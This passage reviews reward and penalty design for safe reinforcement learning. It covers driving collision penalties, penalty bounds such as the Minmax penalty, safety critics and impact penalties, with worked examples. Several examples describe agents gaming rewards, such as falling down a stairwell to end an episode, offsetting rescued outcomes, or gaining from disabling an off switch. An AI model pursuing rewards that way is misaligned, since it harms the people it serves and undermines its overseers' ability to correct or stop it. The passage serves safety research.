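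The other reward, for driving through crowds, was the most cautious of the nine. Its penalty for a collision at v metres per second was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5). At the car's average speed, a crash scores about −2,342, compared with −31 for a successful trip and −120 for sitting still. (The article prints −515.71 for the crash, but its formula and final result both imply −2,342.) Driving and sitting still score the same on average when the car has about one collision per kilometre.

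For comparison, the auditors calculated a crash rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still count as acceptable.

These estimates are rough. Where a paper gave no trip length, the auditors usually assumed one kilometre, and they also assumed speeds and time limits. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by road standards. The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, and they vary widely with place and method. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite one crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one per 24,800 km for San Francisco,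 a more than thirtyfold difference. Even a correction that large would not close a 2,000-fold gap. On the 40-metre trips of the crowd-driving task, a reward that required 2,000 km per collision would have to score a crash over 4 million points below sitting still.

An indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their simulated drivers 1 point for reaching a goal, subtracted 0.75 for each collision, and let them keep driving after a collision. A driver that hits one car on the way to its goal therefore scores 0.25, which is more than it would score by not moving. Yet after training, an average of only 0.44% of the drivers in a test scene collided with anything. In most traffic a skilled driver can reach its goal without a collision, so even a small penalty makes careful driving score highest. The size of the penalty matters when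 safety and progress conflict, as in fog or at a blind junction, and there this reward function would favour going ahead at risks that no passenger would accept.

### Newer reward functions

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on the driving rewards of 2025 and 2026, but some are simple enough to check by hand. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal. Its collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so at 10 metres per second the penalty is between 1 and 4. If a crash ends the car's chance of reaching the goal, and we ignore the smaller reward terms, the indifference point ranges from a 50% risk of crashing at the smallest penalty to a 20% risk at the largest.

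*CaRL* (2025) bases its reward on the percentage of the route completed at each step and subtracts 1 for a collision, which ends the episode. Whether a car that crashes halfway outscores a parked car, which gets 0, depends on the unit used for route completion. If a whole route counts as 100 points, the car that crashes can keep 49. If it counts as 1 point, the same crash scores −0.5, which is worse than staying parked.

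*CriticHack* (2026) proposes a check for a different fault. Before any training, it scores a robot's attempts with a candidate reward and flags the reward if attempts that handle the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object attempts than training on the true reward in the studies that the check flagged, but not in the others. This is better evidence than the driving audit could offer, because the researchers then trained the robots and observed the results.

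*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that come with standard robot benchmarks. On two tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

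### Setting the price on purpose

All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The alternative is to decide what harm is worth before training. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already do this for risks to life. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried a reward built from a truck's actual operating costs and revenue. This reward was hard to learn from, and the researchers tested whether introducing its parts in stages would help.

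Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, would instead ask people to choose between invented outcomes and use each answer to rule out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose the robot's owners know only that the weight is between 0 and 1,000. Asking whether they would accept a 2% risk to the vase for a delivery worth 10 shows whether the weight is above or below 500, and ten such questions narrow it to within 1. The procedure treats each answer as final, so one careless reply could rule out the right weight.

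Some designers try to rule out any trade between task reward and harm. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, sets the whole reward to zero if the system fails any safety-critical criterion, on the grounds that good work elsewhere cannot make up for a lethal error. This stops the system from offsetting an error with points from other criteria. But the rule can still allow a trade between task reward and the risk of harm. If doing nothing also earned zero, a lethal error would score no worse than inaction, and any chance of success would make a dangerous attempt worthwhile. To deter the attempt, the error has to score below inaction.

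### Raising the penalty gradually

Setting the collision penalty to match the real harm of a collision has a practical drawback, because a car that still crashes often may stay parked and get no practice.

If a delivery robot still breaks the vase on half its trips, the short route scores 10 − 0.5λ, which beats staying in the dock only when the penalty weight λ is below 20. At a weight of 100, the robot stays in its dock. Once practice has cut the risk of breakage to 20%, the robot will deliver at any weight below 50, and at a 5% risk it will deliver at any weight below 200.

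Knox and colleagues reply that this justifies changing the weight during training, but not using the wrong final weight. Designers can settle on the true weight first, start training well below it, and raise the weight as the car improves. They can also begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. Once the weight reaches its true value, the best policy under the training reward is also the best under the true reward. Training has to continue after that point, because the robot will have spent its early training at weights below 75, where the short route is best, and still has to learn to take the long one.

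Some current systems increase safety penalties gradually during training. *MILER* (2026) describes a driving system whose penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving rise steadily over the first 2% of training, to keep the car from settling on standing still. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a collision becomes more likely to end the episode with a penalty as a four-legged robot gets better at reaching its goals. Neither result isolates how much the gradual increase contributed.

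A penalty does not always make a learner passive, even without a schedule. In *RLVP* (2026), penalizing specific destructive commands cut their number to a sixth, and the system issued more productive commands than before. The paper recommends penalizing identifiable actions, never penalizing a lack of progress, and making sure the system can find the permitted alternative early in training.

A penalty schedule has to account for any changes in the task reward during training. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a simulated car in five stages and raised the weight on their "safety" term, which mainly governs speed, from 0.6 to 0.9. The crash penalty stayed at 60, but the reward for reaching the goal grew from about 75 points on the shortest routes to more than 1,000 on the longest, so the crash penalty fell from about 80% of the goal reward to less than 6%. The car still reached its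 goal in all 20 episodes recorded in the last stage, but those roads had no other vehicles or pedestrians.

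## How large must a penalty be, and when is it too large?

The delivery robot has only three options, so arithmetic gives the weights at which its best choice changes. A robot that makes thousands of decisions in a row has too many possible policies to list, so researchers have instead looked for penalties that are guaranteed to be large enough whatever the policies are. Their results treat harm as a single event called failure, such as a fall or a crash, so the penalty weight is the number of points deducted for a failure.

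### States from which failure can be avoided

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic systems, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They proved that some finite penalty makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. That policy also collects the most task reward of all the policies that never fail, and any larger penalty has the same effect.

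Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. From any state outside it, the system fails within a finite time, whatever it does. The theorem also requires an upper limit, T, on how many steps the system can delay that failure.

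The proof compares a step that stays inside the viability kernel with a step that leaves it. Staying is better in every case if the penalty p satisfies

r_leave + γ[r_doomed(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − γᵀp] < r_stay + γV_low

The left side is the highest return the policy could get by leaving the kernel: the best possible reward for the step out (r_leave), then the best possible reward on every step while doomed (r_doomed), then the penalty, discounted by at most γᵀ. The right side is the lowest return it could get by staying: the worst reward for a step that stays inside (r_stay), then the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any state in the kernel (V_low). The penalty appears only on the left because a policy that never fails never incurs it. Raising p therefore lowers the left side without limit and doesn't change the right side, so the inequality holds at some finite p. Once it holds,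 the best policy never leaves the kernel and never incurs the penalty, so raising p further changes nothing.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it has driven to the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per second while falling and pays the penalty when it hits the floor. This reward is badly designed, since it makes falling more attractive than driving. If the drive takes five seconds and the fall takes T seconds, the robot stays on the shelf from every starting point when

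p > τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(T/τ) − τ

where τ, in seconds, measures how far ahead the robot's rewards count. (A reward that comes τ seconds later keeps about 37% of its weight.) With τ at one second, a one-second fall requires a penalty of about 4.4 and a five-second fall about 295. The required penalty grows exponentially with the length of the fall because discounting shrinks the penalty while the robot is in the air.

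Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the required penalty only up to a point. For the one-second fall, the required penalty drops from about 59 when τ is 0.2 seconds to 4.4 when τ is one second, but rises to 5.4 when τ is ten seconds. A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the whole unpleasant drive to the far end.

The same researchers computed the smallest sufficient penalty for a simplified satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 point for sitting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the reward was instead 1 point for being near the target height at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect points as it passed through. A third reward subtracted points for high speed and thruster use. It required a penalty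 of 136 because the satellite now lost points in some safe states.

Designers often add rewards like these to speed up learning, but the satellite example shows that they can also raise the penalty needed for safety. Potential-based shaping avoids this if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Massiani and colleagues also advise penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain. For the shelf robot, that means penalizing it when it goes over the edge, rather than when it hits the floor.

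### When failure comes later

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a simpler bound that depends only on the range of the rewards and the delay before failure. They too assume deterministic dynamics. Once the system has failed, it stays in the failed state and loses q points on every later step.

Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. At best, the system earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then loses q forever, for a return of

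[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − qγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the system can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns the lowest reward, r_min, on every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

q > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the bound gives these figures:

| Steps before failure | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty at failure |
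|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

With a delay of ten steps, a penalty of about a tenth of the highest reward is enough, because the system keeps incurring it. With a delay of 500 steps, the penalty must be about 1,400 times as large. A modest penalty is therefore enough for a car that can stop within a second or two, but a system that can make a slow, irreversible mistake, such as letting a bearing wear out, needs a very large penalty or a longer planning horizon.

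The bound is cautious because it compares the unsafe path with the highest rewards to the safe path with the lowest, so in most tasks a smaller penalty would also work. Thomas and colleagues' program computed the penalty from the smallest and largest rewards it had seen so far, using a delay of ten steps. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to run without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with its head. The program earned returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures.

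### The Minmax penalty

When actions have random outcomes, a system may be unable to rule out failure, and a penalty can at most make failure as unlikely as possible. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for this purpose, called the Minmax penalty. It applies to undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe final state. The paper defines a policy as safe if no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state.

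The penalty depends on two properties of the task. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy matters for safety. To find it, take two policies and look for the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. (Taken literally, this makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so such pairs have to be left out.) The reward for entering an unsafe state is then set just below

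min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards for a step.

When zero lies between R_min and R_max, a risky policy can collect at most R_max × D in ordinary rewards, and the safest policy collects at least R_min × D, so taking risks can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D. The risky policy also fails more often, by at least C in the state where the two differ most. A penalty larger than (R_max − R_min) × D / C therefore outweighs any gain from taking risks.

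Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example with a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe state, and the other leads to a middle state and then the goal. Every move has a reward of −1, so without an extra penalty the best policy enters the unsafe state, which ends the task after one move instead of two. A penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. The formula gives the same threshold (−2), with rewards from −1 to 0, D = 2 and C = 1.

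If each action at the start goes the wrong way 40% of the time, the policy that aims for the goal avoids the unsafe state 60% of the time and the other policy avoids it 40% of the time, so C falls to 0.2. Dividing by C makes the penalty five times as large as with full control. At 50%, the choice of action has no effect on safety, so no penalty can help.

### Is the Minmax penalty the smallest that works?

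Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state a converse, that the best policy is unsafe if the penalty is any smaller than the Minmax penalty. This would make the Minmax penalty an exact threshold, as it is in the chain when actions never go wrong. But the chain is a task in which the unsafe state is closer than the goal.

Suppose the distances are swapped, so the goal is one move from the start and the unsafe state is two moves away. D is still 2 and C is still 1, so the Minmax penalty is 2 again. But if entering the unsafe state has a reward of −1, like any other move, going to the goal scores −1 and going to the unsafe state scores −2. The best policy is safe without any special penalty, so the converse is false. Even if the other moves could have any rewards between −1 and 0, a penalty slightly above 1 would always be enough here.

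The Minmax penalty guarantees the lowest possible risk, but it can be larger than necessary. In the delivery robot example, the task ends after one choice, so D is 1. Task rewards run from 0 to 10, and the smallest difference in risk between two options is one percentage point, so C is 0.01. The Minmax penalty is therefore 10/0.01 = 1,000, but the robot already takes its safest option at a penalty of about 700.

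### Learning the penalty during training

Computing D and C requires examining every policy from every state, which is impractical in a large task. The practical method uses the estimates of future reward that many learning programs already keep. It sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest estimates so far, in effect taking C to be 1. If the agent still enters unsafe states by chance, the penalties push the lowest estimate down, and the penalty grows. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as one that works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

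The 2023 experiments began with a small grid containing a wall, a patch of lava and a goal. The agent got 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of its moves were random. The researchers tried fixed lava penalties between 0 and 5. The agent learned to end the episode early in the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to settle on a policy when it was large. The learned penalty was a good balance between too small and too large. As the researchers raised the share of random moves from none to half, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still fell in more often, because it started right beside the lava.

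They then used a harder version of a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs, they compared the learned penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two methods that try to keep harm under a limit, here set to zero. Robots trained with the other three methods earned high returns but kept colliding. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, and the robot still reached its goals, though with lower returns. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, adding random moves made little difference to the failure rate.

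### Why a large penalty can be free or ruinous

Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties above the threshold do not harm the best policy, but the delivery robot stops delivering when the penalty weight passes 700. The two results are consistent because the theorem guarantees only the best policy among those that never fail. Staying put is the only policy that never breaks the vase, so an idle robot satisfies the guarantee.

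Suppose the building also has a courtyard with no vase in it, and a delivery through the courtyard has a task value of 6. This route scores 6 at every weight because there is no risk for the weight to multiply. It becomes the best choice once λ passes 100 and remains so at a million, so in this building a designer can set the penalty much higher than necessary without making the outcome worse.

Real routes always carry some risk. If the courtyard has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something, its score is 6 − λ/1,000,000, and staying put becomes better when λ passes 6 million. The courtyard is therefore the best choice anywhere between about 100 and 6 million, so a designer who knows the right weight only to within a factor of a thousand can still choose well. For the long route, with its 1% risk, the range is only 75 to 700. In general, when the alternative is a risk-free option worth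 nothing, a useful action stops being worthwhile when the penalty exceeds the action's task value divided by its risk, so the safest useful action determines how much room for error a designer has.

Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as there are states from which a policy can avoid failure under any disturbance. If there are no such states, they expect penalizing failure to harm the best policy. Driving on public roads probably has no such states, because another driver can always do something that no car could avoid. A large enough collision penalty then favors staying parked, if that is safer than driving and the reward allows it.

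The Minmax penalty is designed to put safety first, however much task reward is lost. In the tasks that Nangue Tasse and colleagues analyze, agents take detours but don't stay idle, because the theory considers only policies that are certain to finish. They acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse. They also note that the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and they suggest smaller penalties for lesser harms. But a smaller penalty no longer guarantees the lowest possible risk, so designers would again have to decide how much task value to give up to avoid each harm.

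### Caution that comes from learning

A robot can also be idle because its training stalled, even though delivering would score best under the penalty. Designers can check for this by using the penalized reward to score a policy they know does the job well. If that policy scores higher than staying put, as the long route does at a weight of 100, the idle robot has failed to learn. If it scores lower, as the long route does at 1,000, the robot has learned to maximize the penalized reward by staying put.

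Large penalties make such learning failures more likely. The agent in the lava grid took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can also discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. They expect the smallest penalty that is large enough to work best in practice, even though their theorem allows any larger one.

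Neural networks add a further difficulty because they estimate the values of similar states together. The proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, so a larger penalty lowers only the values of the doomed ones. With a neural network, lowering the estimate for a car about to hit a wall may also lower the estimate for a car that still has room to brake, and a larger penalty can make this error larger. According to Massiani and colleagues, it is an open question whether some finite penalty still guarantees a safe and otherwise optimal policy in this setting.

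Designers may also make a learning program pessimistic on purpose. The main theorem of Thomas and colleagues assumes that the program predicts a set of possible next states and rates each action by the worst of them. In their experiments, averaging the predictions worked better, probably because using the worst one was too conservative and hampered exploration.

### A bonus for staying under the limit

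Some methods penalize a policy only after its average harm exceeds a limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey argued that this makes training unstable because the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit. They proposed rewarding the policy for staying below the limit. But if that reward is too large, the policy may fail at its task. In their example, a robot has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond, and the shortest path runs close to the water. A robot that earns more and more for avoiding risk may stay so far from the water that it never reaches the rock.

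Their method, IP3O, limits what the robot can earn this way. Let x be the average harm minus the limit. The method subtracts η × f(x) from the objective, where η sets the strength of the penalty and

f(x) = x if x is zero or more

f(x) = α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x is below zero

Above the limit, f is an ordinary penalty that grows with the excess. Below the limit, f is negative, so subtracting it gives a bonus of at most α. With α at 0.5, reducing harm to one unit below the limit earns a bonus of 0.43, and all further reductions together add less than 0.07. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for keeping a small margin but adds almost nothing for a larger one.

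Hazra and colleagues state that the method reaches a solution of the original problem if η is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an ordinary penalty would hold harm at the limit. But the bonus makes the policy somewhat more cautious than the limit requires. Suppose that, near the limit, each extra unit of harm brings k units of task reward. The best policy then stops where ηe^(x/α) = k, which is α × ln(η/k) below the limit. If η is ten times k and α is 0.5, the margin is about 1.2 units of harm. That is small compared with the limit of 25 that the researchers used, but the margin grows in proportion to α, and their bound on the worst-case error also grows with α.

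They set α separately for each of three groups of simulated tasks:

- In tasks where robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit, α was 0.5. IP3O stayed within the harm limit, and the methods that earned more on two of the robots did not.
- In navigation tasks among hazards, α was 0.1. IP3O often went over the limit but earned much higher rewards, especially in tasks that involved reaching a goal.
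- In a third group, which included gathering objects and circling near a boundary, α was 1. IP3O had the best record of staying within the limit and gave up a little reward.

Varying α on two of the running robots showed the same trade-off between reward and safety. At 0.1, the robots earned more reward but often broke the limit, while raising α above 0.5 improved safety little. IP3O shows that designers can reward caution without making it the main source of reward, but they still have to choose how strongly to reward it.

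### Pessimistic estimates of harm

Many safe-learning programs train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict how much harm will follow each action, and then penalize the policy for the predicted harm. A critic that underestimates harm is dangerous, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposed training it to overestimate the probability of failure.

The effect on the delivery robot depends on which estimates are too high. At a weight of 100, the long route is the best choice. If the critic adds seven percentage points to the risk of both routes, the short route scores 10 − 12 = −2, the long route scores 7 − 8 = −1, and the robot stays put. Without this error, the robot would stay put only at a weight above 700. If the critic instead predicts a 12% risk for everything, including staying put, the short route scores −2, the long route −5 and staying put −12, so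 the robot takes the short route. These predictions are at least as pessimistic as before, but they no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, so the penalty doesn't affect which action the robot chooses.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) describes how conservative critics often predict high harm across large regions, including safe ones, which leaves the policy with little guidance about which way to move. Its alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, is pessimistic mainly where its predictions are uncertain. It estimates uncertainty from how sensitive the network's parameters are to each example. The more uncertain a prediction is, the more strongly training pushes it upward, and the push doubles if the predicted harm is above average. A further step moves the most uncertain predictions toward the harm recorded in similar, better-understood situations,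 so that the policy does not avoid unfamiliar places forever.

In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal among twenty hazards. The researchers compared the slopes of each critic's map of predicted harm with those of the true map. The error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The improvement of about 83% that they report is relative to the ordinary critic.

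The hardest task asked the car to press the right button among fourteen hazards, with an average harm of up to 5 allowed per episode. After training, the researchers ran each car ten times:

| Method | Average reward | Average harm | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 9.09 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary critic | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative critic | 6.33 | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 8.51 | 13.6 | 100% |

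The car with the ordinary critic was clearly overcautious. It never touched a hazard, but it never pressed the button either, although its designers had allowed some harm. This happened with the ordinary critic and not the conservative one, which suggests that a critic can make a car idle even without being deliberately pessimistic. The Uncertain Safety Critic made the car useful again, but the car's average harm was almost three times the limit. None of the four methods both finished the task and stayed within the limit. Harm varied so much between runs that ten runs give only a rough average.

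On the easiest driving task, where the limit was 1, the Uncertain Safety Critic completed every run with an average harm of 0.7, while the other methods in the main comparison averaged between 2.0 and 4.8. Bethell and colleagues also report that it reduces harm by about 40%. In the button task with fewer hazards, that reduction is relative to a car with no safety critic, with average harm during training falling from 9.5 to 6.0. The ordinary and conservative critics averaged about the same harm in that task, 6.0 and 5.6, so the Uncertain Safety Critic improved on them by earning higher rewards.

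## What can a penalty teach besides caution?

A robot that stays in its dock to avoid a penalty at least breaks nothing. But training favors any behavior that raises the total reward, and some ways of lowering a penalty are harmful.

### Ending the episode early

Designers often charge a small penalty for each step so that a system doesn't waste time. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per step, gets 10 points for a delivery, and needs 15 steps to make one. A run lasts at most 50 steps. An open stairwell is two steps from the dock, and a fall ends the run. Delivering scores 10 − 15 = −5, waiting until time runs out scores −50, and driving into the stairwell scores −2. The best policy is therefore to fall down the stairs. (The four-state chain had the same fault.)

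The robot gains by falling because falling ends the run, and the zero reward that follows is better than a negative one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works will behave the same way: if all its rewards are negative and some action is certain to end its run, it takes that action. Shifting the rewards up until they are positive reverses the behavior. *DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a test for learning programs, with two states to move between and an exit. Leaving immediately is best when the reward is −1 per step, and staying is best when it is +1. A program with a built-in bias toward short runs will appear skilled on the −1 version but fail the +1 version.

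*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes two common fixes, a bonus for every step that doesn't end the run and a penalty for ending it. A bonus of 2 points per step would give the delivery robot a net gain of 1 per step. The fall would then score 2 and a prompt delivery 25, but the robot would score highest, at 60, by waiting until the fiftieth step to deliver.

A penalty for ending a run early doesn't reward loitering, but it has to be large enough to make quitting worse than finishing. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) shows one way to set its size. The program lost 1 point for each call to a computationally demanding simulator, up to a limit of L calls, so it could have earned the best possible score, zero, by never calling the simulator and leaving the problem unsolved. The designers subtracted another L − l + 1 points from any unfinished run, where l was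 the number of calls made. Every unfinished run then totaled −(L + 1), one point below the worst finished run.

This rule gives the delivery robot a total of −51 over its 50 steps, whether it falls or runs out of time. Delivering is now the best choice. But if someone locks the door to the customer, waiting scores no better than falling down the stairwell, so the fall still needs its own penalty.

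The task reward matters as much as the penalty here. *RLVP* trained language-model agents on penalties alone, with no reward for finishing, and task success fell to zero in every run. Results were more reliable when the agents also received a small reward for taking the permitted alternative, such as checking a precondition before acting.

### Penalties on changing the world

Since nobody can list everything a robot might break, some researchers have tried penalizing change in general. The reward becomes

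r − λ × d(s, s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and d is a deviation measure, which gives the size of the difference. Both choices affect what the agent learns.

One possible baseline is the starting state of the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. If the customer eats the dish, the world no longer matches its starting state. Suppose the penalty for this difference is 5 points. Taking the dish off the belt on the way to the goal adds no time, so the agent scores 50 if it does this and 45 if it leaves the dish alone. Taking the dish is interference, because it stops a change that someone else causes and that has nothing to do with the agent's task.

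The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the reason to take the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it creates a problem in a second test, where a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent gets 50 points for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 1 point per step for the remaining 18 steps, the agent scores 32 by keeping the vase safe. It scores 47 by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks after three steps. Undoing the benefit of the task in this way to get back to the baseline is called offsetting.

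*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Under this stepwise baseline, the agent loses 1 point once for the rescue and doesn't regain it by breaking the vase afterwards. To catch delayed harm, the method also has to predict what would happen if the agent took no further action.

The deviation measure raises a separate problem. A simple measure checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, but it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states:

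d(s, s′) = average over states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing a box into a corner puts 40 out of reach while pushing it aside puts 5 out of reach. The penalties are then 0.40 and 0.05 before weighting. A measure based only on whether a push can be fully undone would give 1 for both if neither could be.

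Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to earn reward on other goals, which can be random. If Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on goal i after an action, the penalty is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(doing nothing)

The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize disabling the switch.

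### How impact penalties performed

In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the sushi, and most versions of the inaction baseline led it to put the vase back. In a third test, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent has to push a box out of its way. A hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The simple measure failed this test with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility each passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline.

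For each penalty, however, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The tests therefore show that a suitable weight existed, but not that designers could have found it without already knowing which outcomes were harmful.

The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' own grid tests, including an off-switch test that relative reachability failed. But it could also make the agent idle. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal and incurred a penalty equal to the penalty's weight, λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. That was 0.33 at the usual weight of 0.67, but at any weight above 1 it was negative, and the agent never finished.

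Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent had to build or remove certain patterns, and the side effects were disturbances to green cells that the task reward ignored. The results varied by task:

- Where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward.
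- In a building task with many green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward.
- In a removal task, it earned a similar reward but avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. A crude penalty on every changed cell avoided many more but earned less.

The researchers tested the agents on the levels used in training, so these figures are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on new levels. When the researchers raised the penalty weight above 0.5 on one task, the agent stopped moving.

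### Is doing nothing a good baseline?

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the stepwise baseline also has a gap, because it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent delayed damage from its own earlier actions. In the paper's example, a robot has to go to a store, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. When the robot opens the door, the stepwise method predicts the broken vase and subtracts 5 points. From then on, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so closing the door recovers no points. Leaving it open scores −5 and closing it scores −6. The inaction baseline instead assumes the robot did nothing from the start of the episode, so the vase is intact in that baseline. Leaving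 the door open then scores −5 and closing it scores −1.

The same paper tests for interference by removing the task reward and scoring policies on the impact term alone. If any policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the sushi example, taking the dish scores 0 and doing nothing scores −5, so the starting-state baseline fails. The researchers proposed rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable if it had done nothing. They proved that this creates no incentive to interfere when actions have predictable results.

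One recommendation is to run the baseline from the start of the episode, but this brings back the risk of offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that only some offsetting is undesirable. A robot should close a door it opened on the way to its goal, but it should not break a vase that its task was to rescue. One proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result could also outweigh the penalty for side effects, that many tasks have no single finished state, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the problem is unsolved.

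Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future, so the penalty discourages ordinary movement as well as harmful actions.

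Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that this can skip the safe range. If the delivery robot's long route carried a 3% risk to the vase instead of 1%, that route would be the best choice only at weights between 150 and about 233. A designer who started at 500 and kept halving the weight would see the robot stay put at 500 and 250, then take the short route at 125.

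### Measured harm and actual harm

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't help if the penalty measured the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose operators penalize the mass of its waste. Suppose two processes make the same product, worth 100 points. One releases 10 kg of toxic waste, and the other releases 50 kg of oxygen. At 1 point per kilogram, the toxic process scores 90 and the harmless one 50. No weight makes the harmless process the best choice, and above 10 points per kilogram, shutting the plant scores higher than running either process.

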